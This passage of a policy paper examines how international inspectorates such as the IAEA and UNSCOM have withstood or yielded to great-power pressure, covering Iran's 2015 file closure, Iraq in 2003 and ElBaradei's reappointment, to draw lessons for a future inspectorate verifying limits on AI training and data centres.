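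The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the deal between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the European Union), repeated the December date. In the same paragraph, the six powers promised to submit a resolution to the board "with a view to closing the issue". They added that the board remained free to decide, but they had announced the outcome they wanted five months before anyone could read the report.

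The great powers had not made the deal depend on whether Iran's answers satisfied the IAEA. Emily Landau and Ephraim Asculai criticised the outcome in *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, and pointed out that the deal required only that Amano submit a report.

The agency had been seeking answers for more than three and a half years and now had three months to get them. Its experts held meetings in Iran on seven days in September and October and carried out checks at sites on five days.

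### Seven samples from Parchin

The most disputed checks took place at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Intelligence from member states indicated that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder there, designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Engineers could use such a chamber to study how a bomb's core would compress, without using nuclear material. The agency first asked to visit in February 2012. Satellite images later showed that Iran had shrouded the building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five structures nearby and scraped the ground around it.

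In August 2015 the Associated Press published *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran*, a transcript of a draft arrangement for the site. Under the draft, Iran would supply seven samples from inside one building and samples from two points outside the complex, using its own equipment and the IAEA's containers and seals. Amano would then visit as a "dignitary guest". The transcript misnames the country as the "Islamic State of Iran", which gave sceptics a reason to doubt it, but two officials told the Associated Press that the draft did not differ from the final text.

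In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) replied that the arrangement was "technically sound" and that he had a legal duty to keep it confidential, as with hundreds of others. A month later, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, he confirmed the most controversial point, that Iranians had taken the samples, but said the agency had monitored the process and could vouch for the samples' authenticity.

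Accounts differ on how closely the agency's staff watched the sampling at Parchin. An Iranian spokesman said the agency's experts had not been physically present, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*, which noted that they usually take such samples themselves. Western diplomats had described a plan for inspectors to be at Parchin overseeing the Iranian technicians, according to Murphy and Nasralla's *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*. Erdbrink and Sanger's *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (2015) described monitoring by video, still cameras and satellite positioning.

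Tariq Rauf, a former agency official, defended the method in an analysis on the Arms Control Association's website. He argued that inspectors can carry traces of nuclear material on their clothes from earlier visits elsewhere, and that several laboratories must get matching results before the agency accepts a finding. Requiring matching results catches mistakes in the analysis, but not a sample taken from the wrong surface.

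Iran had said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories found none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left in the samples. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove anything. New satellite images also supported the earlier signs of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The agency reported that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had gone on. It never established what Iran had used the building for. The agency might have learned more from better sampling in 2015, though by then Iran had been renovating for three and a half years.

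### The report and the resolution

Amano sent the board the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) on 2 December. The agency concluded that Iran had coordinated a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards, including computer modelling of such a device between 2005 and 2009. It judged that none of the work had advanced beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible indications that weapons work took place after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to such work.

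The staff also recorded that Iran had declined to discuss some metallurgical work and some modelling, on the grounds that they had no nuclear purpose. They noted that the agency had received no new information since 2011 in three of the 12 areas, including preparations for a nuclear test.

The six powers submitted their promised resolution, and on 15 December the 35-member board adopted it by consensus. Its full text appears in The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015).

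| Subject | Agency's report, 2 December | Board's resolution, 15 December |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the end of 2003 | A coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device | Not mentioned |
| Work after 2003 | Some activities, with no credible sign of any after 2009 | Not mentioned |
| Iran's cooperation | Every road-map step taken on time, but some questions refused and verification at Parchin undermined | Every road-map step taken on time |
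| Next step | Left to the board | Inquiry closed; 12 earlier resolutions to lapse once Iran carried out agreed parts of the deal |

The board "notes" the report in one paragraph. In the next, it notes that Iran and the agency had carried out the road-map on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". It closed the case on the grounds that the work had finished on time, without stating whether Iran's answers were true. The 2005 finding of non-compliance was one of the 12 resolutions due to lapse.

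The US and Iranian governments then described the outcome in incompatible ways. US Secretary of State John Kerry's statement welcomed the resolution and repeated the finding that Iran had pursued a coordinated programme until 2003. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said on television that the agency and its board had admitted Iran had never strayed from its peaceful path. His claim contradicted the agency's report but nothing in the resolution.

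Closing the inquiry soon produced what the powers wanted. According to Davenport (2016), in *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work*, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in October that some of Iran's steps would have to wait until the board ended the inquiry. On 28 December, 13 days after the vote, Iran shipped about nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Kerry said the shipment more than tripled the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, which had been two to three months.

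### What the staff gave up

Critics and defenders agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much the inquiry was still worth. *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) found that for most of the 12 issues the agency had merely restated its evidence from 2011. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015, *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran*). Landau and Asculai thought the agency had played a "submissive role" in a script that the six powers had written.

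Davenport (2015), in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*, made the main case for closing the file. The alert argued that nobody could realistically expect Iran to confess, and that the agency could police the deal without every detail of past work because it already monitored Iran on the assumption that Iran had the necessary knowledge. Inspectors would also get wider access under the deal than before. Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, called the report "factual, technically sound and balanced" and left the decision to the governments. He admitted that the agency had not been able to reconstruct every detail.

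Criticism also came from the opposite direction. Rauf's account cites Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, who concluded that most of the allegations were groundless.

The critics are right that the inquiry did not go deep enough. The staff accepted an unusual sampling method and a timetable that suited the deal, then issued a final assessment with important questions still open. But even Landau and Asculai called the agency's conclusions "damning" and blamed the powers for the closure of the case. Nobody has shown that the staff changed the finding itself to please anyone.

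Amano had reasons to be lenient. The deal would give his agency a much larger job, which he expected to cost €9.2 million a year, and he asked for the money in the speech presenting the report. Declaring Iran innocent would also have made that December easier for both Tehran and the six powers. He did not do so, but the staff may still have softened their wording in anticipation, and "feasibility and scientific studies" is the phrase most open to that suspicion.

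Still, the case is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the powers did not need a false report. In 2015 they cared about the board's decision, which they could get whatever Amano wrote. The model of overruling assumes that governments care about the finding itself. On that assumption, if the powers wanted a finding of 0 and the staff reported 7, replacing the report would have gained each power 7 points, so the report would have stood only if c, the loss from overruling it, was at least 7. But rewriting the actual report would have spared them only some embarrassment, worth perhaps 1 point, so a c of 1 would have protected it.

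Washington would also have struggled to dispute the finding because, as Davenport pointed out, it closely resembled what American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007. Joint pressure would have tested the staff more severely if Iran had insisted on exoneration as a condition of the deal.

### The questions return

The agency's investigation of Iran's covert work paused from 2015 to 2018, while the deal was in effect, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025). In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed it on 30 April, and eight days later Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, after which the six powers no longer had a common interest in keeping the file closed.

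The archive supported the agency's finding that Iran had an organised programme before 2004. It also included a plan for five warheads, which made the description "feasibility and scientific studies" look too mild. The staff had not seen these documents, so the mild description does not make the 2015 report dishonest, but the archive shows how much a fuller inquiry might have uncovered.

In 2018 and 2019 the agency reviewed its information and began asking about undeclared nuclear material and activities. Its questions eventually covered four sites: Lavisan-Shian, Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad. The 2015 report had already mentioned Marivan, where the staff thought Iran had tested explosives in 2003. At Turquzabad, a warehouse district that Netanyahu had named in a speech, inspectors took samples in 2019 that contained uranium particles.

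By then the United States and China were pressing in opposite directions. When the board called on Iran in June 2020 to cooperate over the sites, China and Russia voted against. In November 2024 the board asked for a comprehensive report, which Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who had succeeded Amano, delivered on 31 May 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

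Iran replied that its security services had found signs that sabotage caused the contamination, and it disputed the agency's impartiality. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* took the report as clear evidence of past violations, but noted that the agency had found no evidence of a current illicit programme.

### The vote of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The board decides most matters by a simple majority of the votes cast, so China and Russia could not block the resolution, just as they could not save José Bustani's job at the chemical weapons organisation in 2002. In 2015 they had joined the United States in closing a case about much the same conduct. The agency's description of that conduct changed little between the two decisions,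 from a "coordinated effort" to a "structured" programme.

The next morning Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. A few days before the US bombing, Grossi had said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The agency's finding about Iran's past was honest, but Grossi could not control what governments did with it, and both attackers had their own intelligence services.

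Since the strikes, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The sanctions resumed in late September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. In November the board asked Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the revived resolutions as well. The full title of his June 2026 report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is almost identical to that of the agenda item the board agreed in 2015 to drop.

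Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that the war that began on 28 February 2026 had brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In a confidential report that November, the agency gave its last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, but could not verify where the material was, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Grossi has said that this amount would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The agency also said it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced just before the 2025 strikes.

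At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Russia and China did not join them. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported the Iranian ambassador's reply that blaming Iran for the interruption confused the victim with the aggressor. All six powers had closed the file together, but the four Western powers were now demanding answers, and Russia and China had voted against reopening it.

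### Destroyed or postponed?

The finding stayed on record after the board closed the file. The board published the report on the day it ended the inquiry, so anyone who doubted Rouhani's version could check it. The resolution also preserved the agency's right to investigate new evidence, and the staff used that right from 2018. In effect, the six powers postponed the consequences of the finding by almost ten years, and in return got a deal that restrained Iran for part of that time.

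The outcome was worse for the questions that the staff had not answered. Landau and Asculai had warned that lifting sanctions would remove the means of making Iran cooperate later. In a June 2025 resolution, the IAEA's board still complained that Iran had not explained where nuclear material and contaminated equipment had gone. Keeping the file open might not have produced those answers either, because Iran had been evasive for years before 2015, but it would have given inspectors a reason to keep asking while the evidence was fresher.

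The revival also depended on Israel stealing the archive and the United States losing interest in protecting the deal, neither of which the agency controlled. If Washington and Beijing had both remained committed to the deal, the staff would have had the same legal right to ask questions, but probably less evidence to ask about and less support when Iran refused to answer. An AI inspectorate could lose more evidence by waiting. Inspectors found uranium at Turquzabad long after the work it came from, but a data centre operator can erase a training run's logs in minutes.

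## What a good reputation protects

Yukiya Amano's 2015 report on Iran survived partly because none of the six powers needed to falsify it. When powerful members want a different finding, an inspectorate needs another defence, and the most obvious one is its reputation for having been right before.

### How a record becomes a defence

Institutionalists argue that allies stop believing a report once they learn that a superpower dictated it. The superpower has more to lose when the inspectors have a record of accurate findings, because most governments have no spy satellites and few agents abroad, and come to rely on inspectors who have been right before. If the superpower forces a false finding, these governments will trust the next report less too, and that lasting damage is a large part of what it loses by overruling the inspectors.

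A hypothetical example shows how much dictated findings can weaken an inspection report. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country is hiding a data centre, and will join sanctions if it becomes at least 75 percent sure. The inspectors report a violation in 90 percent of the cases where one exists and, by mistake, in 10 percent of the cases where none does. Their report leaves the ally 90 percent sure, so it joins. Now suppose the ally learns that a superpower dictates a guilty finding in half of all cases, whatever the evidence. The inspectors would then report a violation in 95 percent of the cases where one exists and 55 percent of the cases where none does, so the same report leaves the ally only about 63 percent sure. The superpower loses the ally's help with sanctions, even when the inspectors reached their conclusion freely.

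In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson uses similar reasoning to explain why strong states seek an institution's approval before they use force. Foreign leaders worry about what the strong state will do next. Going through a body it doesn't control delays that state and limits its freedom of action. A state with larger ambitions would be less willing to accept this, so foreign leaders are reassured when a state does. Foreign publics know little about the dispute, so they use a neutral body's endorsement as a shortcut for judging it. Support from like-minded allies is much less informative, because those allies would probably have agreed anyway.

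Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions before it attacked Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Nearly forty countries sent personnel, and the payments to Washington that Thompson lists total about $54 billion. Most came from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had strong reasons of their own to pay. Germany and Japan together contributed about $16.5 billion, and Thompson counts both among the countries that will not intervene without an international mandate.

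Reputation is a less reliable restraint on the international body itself. In *Reputation and Accountability*, Daugirdas drew on the UN's response to cholera in Haiti to argue that reputation works poorly as a restraint when the facts are uncertain, and that international organisations can prolong the uncertainty because they control key information. It also works poorly when different audiences apply different standards. An inspectorate has this problem because host governments want it to be accommodating and everyone else wants it to be independent. The joint UN and African Union peacekeeping mission in Darfur had to keep the Sudanese government's goodwill. In 2014 a former spokesperson alleged that the mission was underreporting the government's attacks on civilians and peacekeepers, and an inquiry confirmed that the mission had withheld information even from UN headquarters.

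### Blix and ElBaradei on Iraq

After the 1991 war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons and equipment before they left in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 under a resolution the Council adopted unanimously. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had earlier led the IAEA, headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian who then led the IAEA, was responsible for the nuclear inspections.

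Washington was preparing for war and had little faith in the inspections. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney warned that the inspectors' return might bring "false comfort", according to Arms Control Today's *UN-Iraq Talks Fail to Yield Progress on Inspections*. President George W. Bush called the inspections "not encouraging" when they had barely begun. Time's *The Trouble With Inspections* reported that Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, spent most of an hour pushing Blix to take a hard line on interviews with Iraqi scientists. She was pressing him about method, and Blix also wanted interviews without Iraqi officials in the room.

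Hans Blix's first major update, *An Update on Inspection* (27 January 2003), gave Washington plenty of material for its case against Iraq. Blix credited Iraq with opening its sites but said that it "appears not to have come to a genuine acceptance" of disarmament. An Iraqi air force document recorded 6,500 fewer chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran than Iraq had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix also saw "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it admitted.

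On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American intelligence to the Council. Nine days later, in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003), Blix reported that more than 400 inspections had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. He refused to conclude either that the missing material existed or that it didn't. He also questioned one of Powell's examples, satellite images of a munitions depot that analysts had interpreted as showing a clean-up before an inspection. Blix said the two images were taken several weeks apart and the movement at the site could just as easily have been routine. He did agree with Washington on one violation, because missile experts had unanimously judged that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 could fly farther than allowed.

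Blix acknowledged that governments had sources that inspectors lacked, but said inspectors had to rely "only on evidence, which they can, themselves, examine and present publicly". This rule lets inspectors build a reputation, because outsiders can check their reasoning and later compare it with the facts.

On 7 March both men reported again. In the *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix said that inspectors had found no sign of the mobile or underground weapons facilities that intelligence agencies had described. Iraq had destroyed 34 of the illegal missiles under supervision. He wanted more time, which the United Nations summarised as "not years, nor weeks, but months".

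ElBaradei was more definite, reporting that after three months he had "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, drew on 218 inspections at 141 sites. Washington had pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency's specialists traced the tubes' specifications to a rocket project from before 1987 and concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. They also compared papers describing a sale of uranium from Niger with real letters from Niger's government, and found the papers "not authentic".

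Cheney responded nine days later in NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003). "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," he said, adding that the IAEA had consistently underestimated or missed what Iraq was doing. He had a point about the past, since the agency had missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. An inspectorate that defends itself with its record also has to answer for its past failures.

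The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March and the war began the next day. Blix recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that the Council never decided on the work programme he had drafted. ElBaradei asked for his inspectors to return after the invasion, but Washington relied mainly on its own search teams. Those teams confirmed ElBaradei's conclusion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, though soldiers later came across chemical munitions made before 1991. Blix had been less prescient than ElBaradei, because the anthrax that worried him never turned up, but he had rightly presented it as an open question.

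### What the war cost Washington

The inspectors reported honestly and both kept their posts, but they lost their access and the US government ignored their findings. Washington did not need to change those findings, because it could go to war without them. Doing so did hurt the United States, which Thompson notes had considerable difficulty getting other countries to help with peacekeeping and reconstruction. In a January 2003 poll he cites, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

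The best evidence of the value of the IAEA's reputation came from Cheney. In September 2006 an interviewer asked him why anyone should believe American intelligence on Iran after Iraq. Cheney answered that much of the information came from IAEA inspections, and called the agency "an international body that I think most people wouldn't question" (Iran Watch's *Meet the Press Interview with Dick Cheney, US Vice President (Excerpts)* (2006)). The interviewer reminded him that in 2003 he had called ElBaradei wrong. If Washington had forced the agency to endorse the Niger papers, it would have lost a credible source it needed three years later. Nothing suggests that Cheney weighed this at the time, so a government's interest in keeping the agency credible may protect inspectors less than it should in the months when that government most wants a particular answer.

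### The campaign against a third term

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in November 2005, and the Bush administration wanted him to leave. Its official reason was a guideline that heads of UN bodies should serve no more than two terms, though his two predecessors had each served at least four. *Washington Post interview with Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2005) suggested that the real grievance might be his correct assessment of Iraq. American officials also thought he was too soft on Iran.

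The rules favoured Washington. A director-general needed two-thirds of the IAEA's 35-member board, or 24 votes, so the United States could block a candidate with eleven other members. Removing José Bustani, by contrast, had required two-thirds of the votes cast. Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that the United States also paid about a quarter of the IAEA's budget.

The campaign failed first because it had no rival candidate. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, declined to run, and two Japanese diplomats appear to have done the same. The agency was investigating nuclear work in Brazil and South Korea, which hurt the candidates from those countries. Diplomats said nobody would stand without support, but nobody would promise support to a candidate who hadn't stood.

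All 15 countries that American diplomats asked for help also refused, including allies such as Britain, Canada and Australia, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that even close friends of the administration seemed reluctant to join what they saw as revenge for Iraq. It also reported that American officials were searching dozens of intercepted calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats for something to use against him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of misconduct. A European diplomat told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the affair "only reinforces ElBaradei".

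The administration was also divided. Linzer reported that John Bolton was eager to remove ElBaradei, and that he and Powell disagreed over whether to use diplomatic capital on this when it might instead get the board to be tougher with Iran. John Wolf, who had recently left a senior State Department post on non-proliferation, told Linzer that campaigns others thought spiteful had soured the atmosphere even where American concerns were legitimate.

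By June 2005 American officials were offering to drop their objections to a third term for ElBaradei if he would "get tougher on Iran", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Washington Wavers on ElBaradei* (2005). Rice, by then secretary of state, met him on 9 June, and the United States dropped its opposition. Four days later the board recommended him by consensus (Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*).

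Being right about Iraq surely helped ElBaradei, because it made the campaign against him look like punishment for accuracy. But his supporters also had other motives. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and he favoured negotiation. Developing countries liked having one of their own in the post. The contrast with Bustani suggests that fame matters as well as accuracy. Linzer attributed the mild reaction to Bustani's removal mostly to his organisation's low profile and its members' wish to stay out of the quarrel over Iraq.

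Not everyone thought ElBaradei deserved his reputation. Bolton later accused him of altering inspectors' reports to protect Iran, according to The Washington Times (2011), but Bolton had tried to oust him and was not a neutral witness. Olli Heinonen, who became the agency's head of inspections in 2005, made a narrower criticism that is harder to dismiss. He said the public reports on Iran did not always match the tone of private discussions, though a mismatch in tone is much less serious than a false finding. *The IAEA are in America's corner on Iran, says Mehdi Hasan* (Hasan, 2011) criticized the agency from the other side, praising ElBaradei's independence and accusing the agency of losing it under Amano. If an agency's standing depends partly on its head, a superpower can wait until a new one is elected.

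### Were they saved by other great powers?

Realists can explain this by the support Blix and ElBaradei had from France, Russia and China, which opposed the rush to war. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) observed that both camps among the Council's permanent members could find support in what Blix reported. France supplied surveillance aircraft and Russia offered one, though the United States also lent a spy plane. On this reading, the inspectors' reputation was incidental, and Iraq was another case of powerful states pressing in opposite directions, in which nearly every theory predicts an honest report.

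That explanation mostly fits 2003. It fits 2005 less well, because Britain and Australia refused Washington even though they had sent troops to Iraq and had no interest in celebrating ElBaradei, who had contradicted the case for war. But they were refusing only one superpower, and France and Germany had already taken his side.

### Whom would two superpowers need to convince?

If the United States and China both want a third country found guilty, they may not need the inspectors' good reputation. In Thompson's theory, approval from states with different interests is persuasive, and Washington and Beijing differ about most things. Suppose the ally from the earlier example, which needs to be 75 percent sure, thinks the two would jointly accuse a guilty country 80 percent of the time and an innocent one 20 percent. Their accusation alone raises its confidence in the country's guilt from 50 to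 80 percent, so it joins the sanctions without waiting for a report. The accusation would persuade it less if it suspected that the two had traded favours.

The superpowers would still have reason to care what others believed. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies supply equipment, materials and memory chips that the AI industry depends on, and their governments would have to help enforce many restrictions. Legislators and voters in the United States might object to a fabricated charge. Countries that admit inspectors would have the most at stake. After seeing a neighbour condemned on false evidence, they would have good reason to restrict visits, and the superpowers would no longer be able to monitor the data centres they most wanted to watch.

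Even weak states can make trouble in this way. After the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan in 1998, an American policymaker quoted by Thompson complained that it had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". But in 2003 the invasion of Iraq went ahead even though several smaller members of the Security Council, with other great powers on their side, withheld their support for a second resolution. If the United States and China applied pressure together, a government that depended on American chips could not escape Washington's displeasure by turning to China.

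The inspectorate's head would also find it harder to win reappointment. On a board with the IAEA's size and rules, two superpowers would need only ten more votes to block it, or five each if they divided the lobbying. Third countries' cooperation might therefore protect a finding in a minor case when the superpowers need those countries' help for years. It probably would not protect a finding that both superpowers badly wanted changed, against a country they could punish by themselves.

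If the United States and China were both breaking the limits and staying silent about each other's violations, they would want other countries to believe that they were complying. A certificate from a respected inspectorate would help, so both would have good reason to protect its reputation while keeping its staff away from the sites where the violations were happening.

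## What professional staff and outside scrutiny protect

A superpower that forces a false finding damages its credibility only if others find out. The staff who drafted the honest version know first. If they keep quiet, others can find out only if someone outside the inspectorate can check the evidence.

### Whom the staff work for

Most international bodies first try to protect their staff's independence through formal promises. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government and obliges governments not to influence them, and the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation have similar rules. New officials accept these duties in a signed declaration or an oath. Because such promises are hard to enforce, rules about who gets hired, who pays them and how long they stay matter at least as much.

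Secondment is the riskiest staffing arrangement. A government lends an official for a few years, often keeps paying their salary, and later takes them back. An inspector who embarrasses their home government may return to a worse job. Permanent staff don't face this risk, but some inspectorates avoid permanent careers so that their experts stay up to date. The chemical weapons organisation normally limits staff to seven years, after which many need a new employer, which may be a government.

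The Second World War tested such loyalties. In May and June 1940, the League of Nations (the forerunner of the UN) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) gave their staff 24 hours to choose between resigning and having their contracts suspended. Kim and Gray (2025), in *The Determinants of ‘International Men’*, compiled records on 1,255 officials who had joined before the war. They treated the 385 who received compensation in 1940 as loyal, because only officials still in service qualified for it.

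Officials who had once worked for their own governments were less likely to stay. The gap was about 9 percentage points among the 580 League officials with complete records and 28 points among 58 at the ILO. Long-serving officials were more likely to stay at the ILO, but there was no clear link between length of service and staying at the League. This suggests that selecting staff for loyalty is more dependable than trying to teach it.

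The results are preliminary, and convenience explains some of them. Swiss officials, who already lived near the Geneva offices, were 26 points more likely to stay with the League. Former civil servants may have left because they had jobs to go back to. Staying in a job during wartime is also different from refusing to change a report. Still, the finding is a concern for any inspectorate, because the people who understand weapons best have usually worked for a government that makes them.

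Cortell and Peterson argue in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* that staff develop aims of their own when they share a profession, and that officials on loan from governments are less likely to share an outlook. Whether staff can pursue those aims then depends on whether the organisation's rules let them act without asking member states first, and on how many states it takes to reverse what they do. The World Health Organization, for example, did not issue travel warnings before the SARS epidemic of 2003. Its medical staff introduced them, although the staff needed at least tacit support from some member states.

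An inspectorate's staff would have similar freedom if the head could publish findings without the board's approval and only a large majority could withdraw them. But this protection would still depend on having some supporters among the members, which is a weakness when the two strongest members, the United States and China, are both hostile and can pressure the rest.

None of this helps if the staff care mainly about themselves. *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want* (Ege, 2020) sorts officials' behaviour into four types, according to whether they calculate consequences or do what their role requires, and whether they serve the organisation's purposes or their own. Most of the 39 recent articles that Ege reviewed portrayed officials as responsible, meaning that they do what their role requires and serve the organisation. This is a count of scholars' views, so it is weak evidence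 of how officials behave when their jobs are at stake. Ege also notes that UN agencies have become more reluctant to offer permanent contracts, which leaves more staff at risk of losing their jobs.

### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 until Hans Blix's commission replaced it, had few of these protections. Governments supplied and paid its professional staff, while the UN paid only support staff such as accountants and secretaries, according to an official in a UN oral history. France provided protective suits, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopters. Until Iraqi oil sales began to fund it in the late 1990s, UNSCOM had no UN budget and depended on "handouts, especially from Washington", according to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum. The US Air Force flew the U-2 spy planes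 that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM.

UNSCOM's borrowed experts were good at finding weapons. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and overseen or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM had also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had hidden until 1995. Fourteen of the 20 members of Celso Amorim's panel came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly assessing their own work. But the panel's judgement that most of the banned programmes were gone held up after the 2003 invasion.

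UNSCOM's weakness was its dependence on intelligence agencies with their own purposes. At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. These services both hid weapons and protected Saddam Hussein, so the same intercepts served disarmament and espionage. Washington gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes the month before.

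A second operation had less to do with disarmament. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used them to listen to Iraqi military communications. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that the newspaper's sources said UNSCOM did not know. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing about the operation. According to the NZ Herald, the former inspector Åke Sellström later recalled a colleague who made too many copies of documents and others who went to their embassies at night.

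The spying gave opponents of UNSCOM's findings a reason to dismiss them, although nobody showed that it had made the findings false. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq used the allegations as an excuse to expel American inspectors and later all of UNSCOM's staff. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Butler left in June 1999, and the Security Council closed UNSCOM that December.

Amorim's panel had recommended using UN employees wherever possible. It also wanted dealings with intelligence agencies to be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute, so that governments could give inspectors tips but get nothing in return. This rule protects an inspectorate's standing but limits what it learns, because governments that get nothing back have less reason to share. Blix's commission employed its own staff as UN officials. But the Council also gave itself closer supervision of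 the chairman and left the new commission less independent, according to the Washington Institute. The reform made inspectors less dependent on individual governments and more dependent on the Council, so it protects them better against one great power than against several acting together.

### Who can check an inspectorate

Staff are more likely to resist pressure, and governments are less likely to apply it, if someone else could discover a false report. Several groups might be able to do so.

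| Who checks | What they can compare with the finding | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board members | The full report and the staff's briefings | They may want the same finding |
| Other states' agencies | Their own satellites, sensors and informants | They may keep what they know secret |
| Academics and satellite firms | Published data and commercial images | They cannot see inside buildings |
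| Journalists | Leaked drafts and interviews | They need a source |
| Whistleblowers | Original measurements and instructions | They may lose their jobs |

The dispute over China's alleged nuclear test was a favourable case for outside scrutiny, because neither government could have stopped the Norwegian seismologists from publishing their own assessment. Outside experts would find AI harder to assess, since tremors can be measured from abroad but most evidence about AI would stay inside data centres.

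Independent experts also affect whether governments believe a truthful report. Fang and Stone's *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* finds, in a formal model with three players, that an international body is more persuasive when a country's own experts do not share its outlook. In the model, an international organisation receives private information about a possible crisis and sends the government a message. The government can keep control of policy or hand the decision to a domestic expert who knows local conditions. Changing policy burdens the government but not the organisation or the expert, so the government has reason to distrust both.

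As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an inspectorate's evidence makes it either 80 percent or 20 percent likely that a company is conducting a forbidden training run. The government will act only if the inspectorate raises the alarm. It will then hand the case to its technical agency, which can discover the truth and shut the site down. The inspectorate wants only the right outcome.

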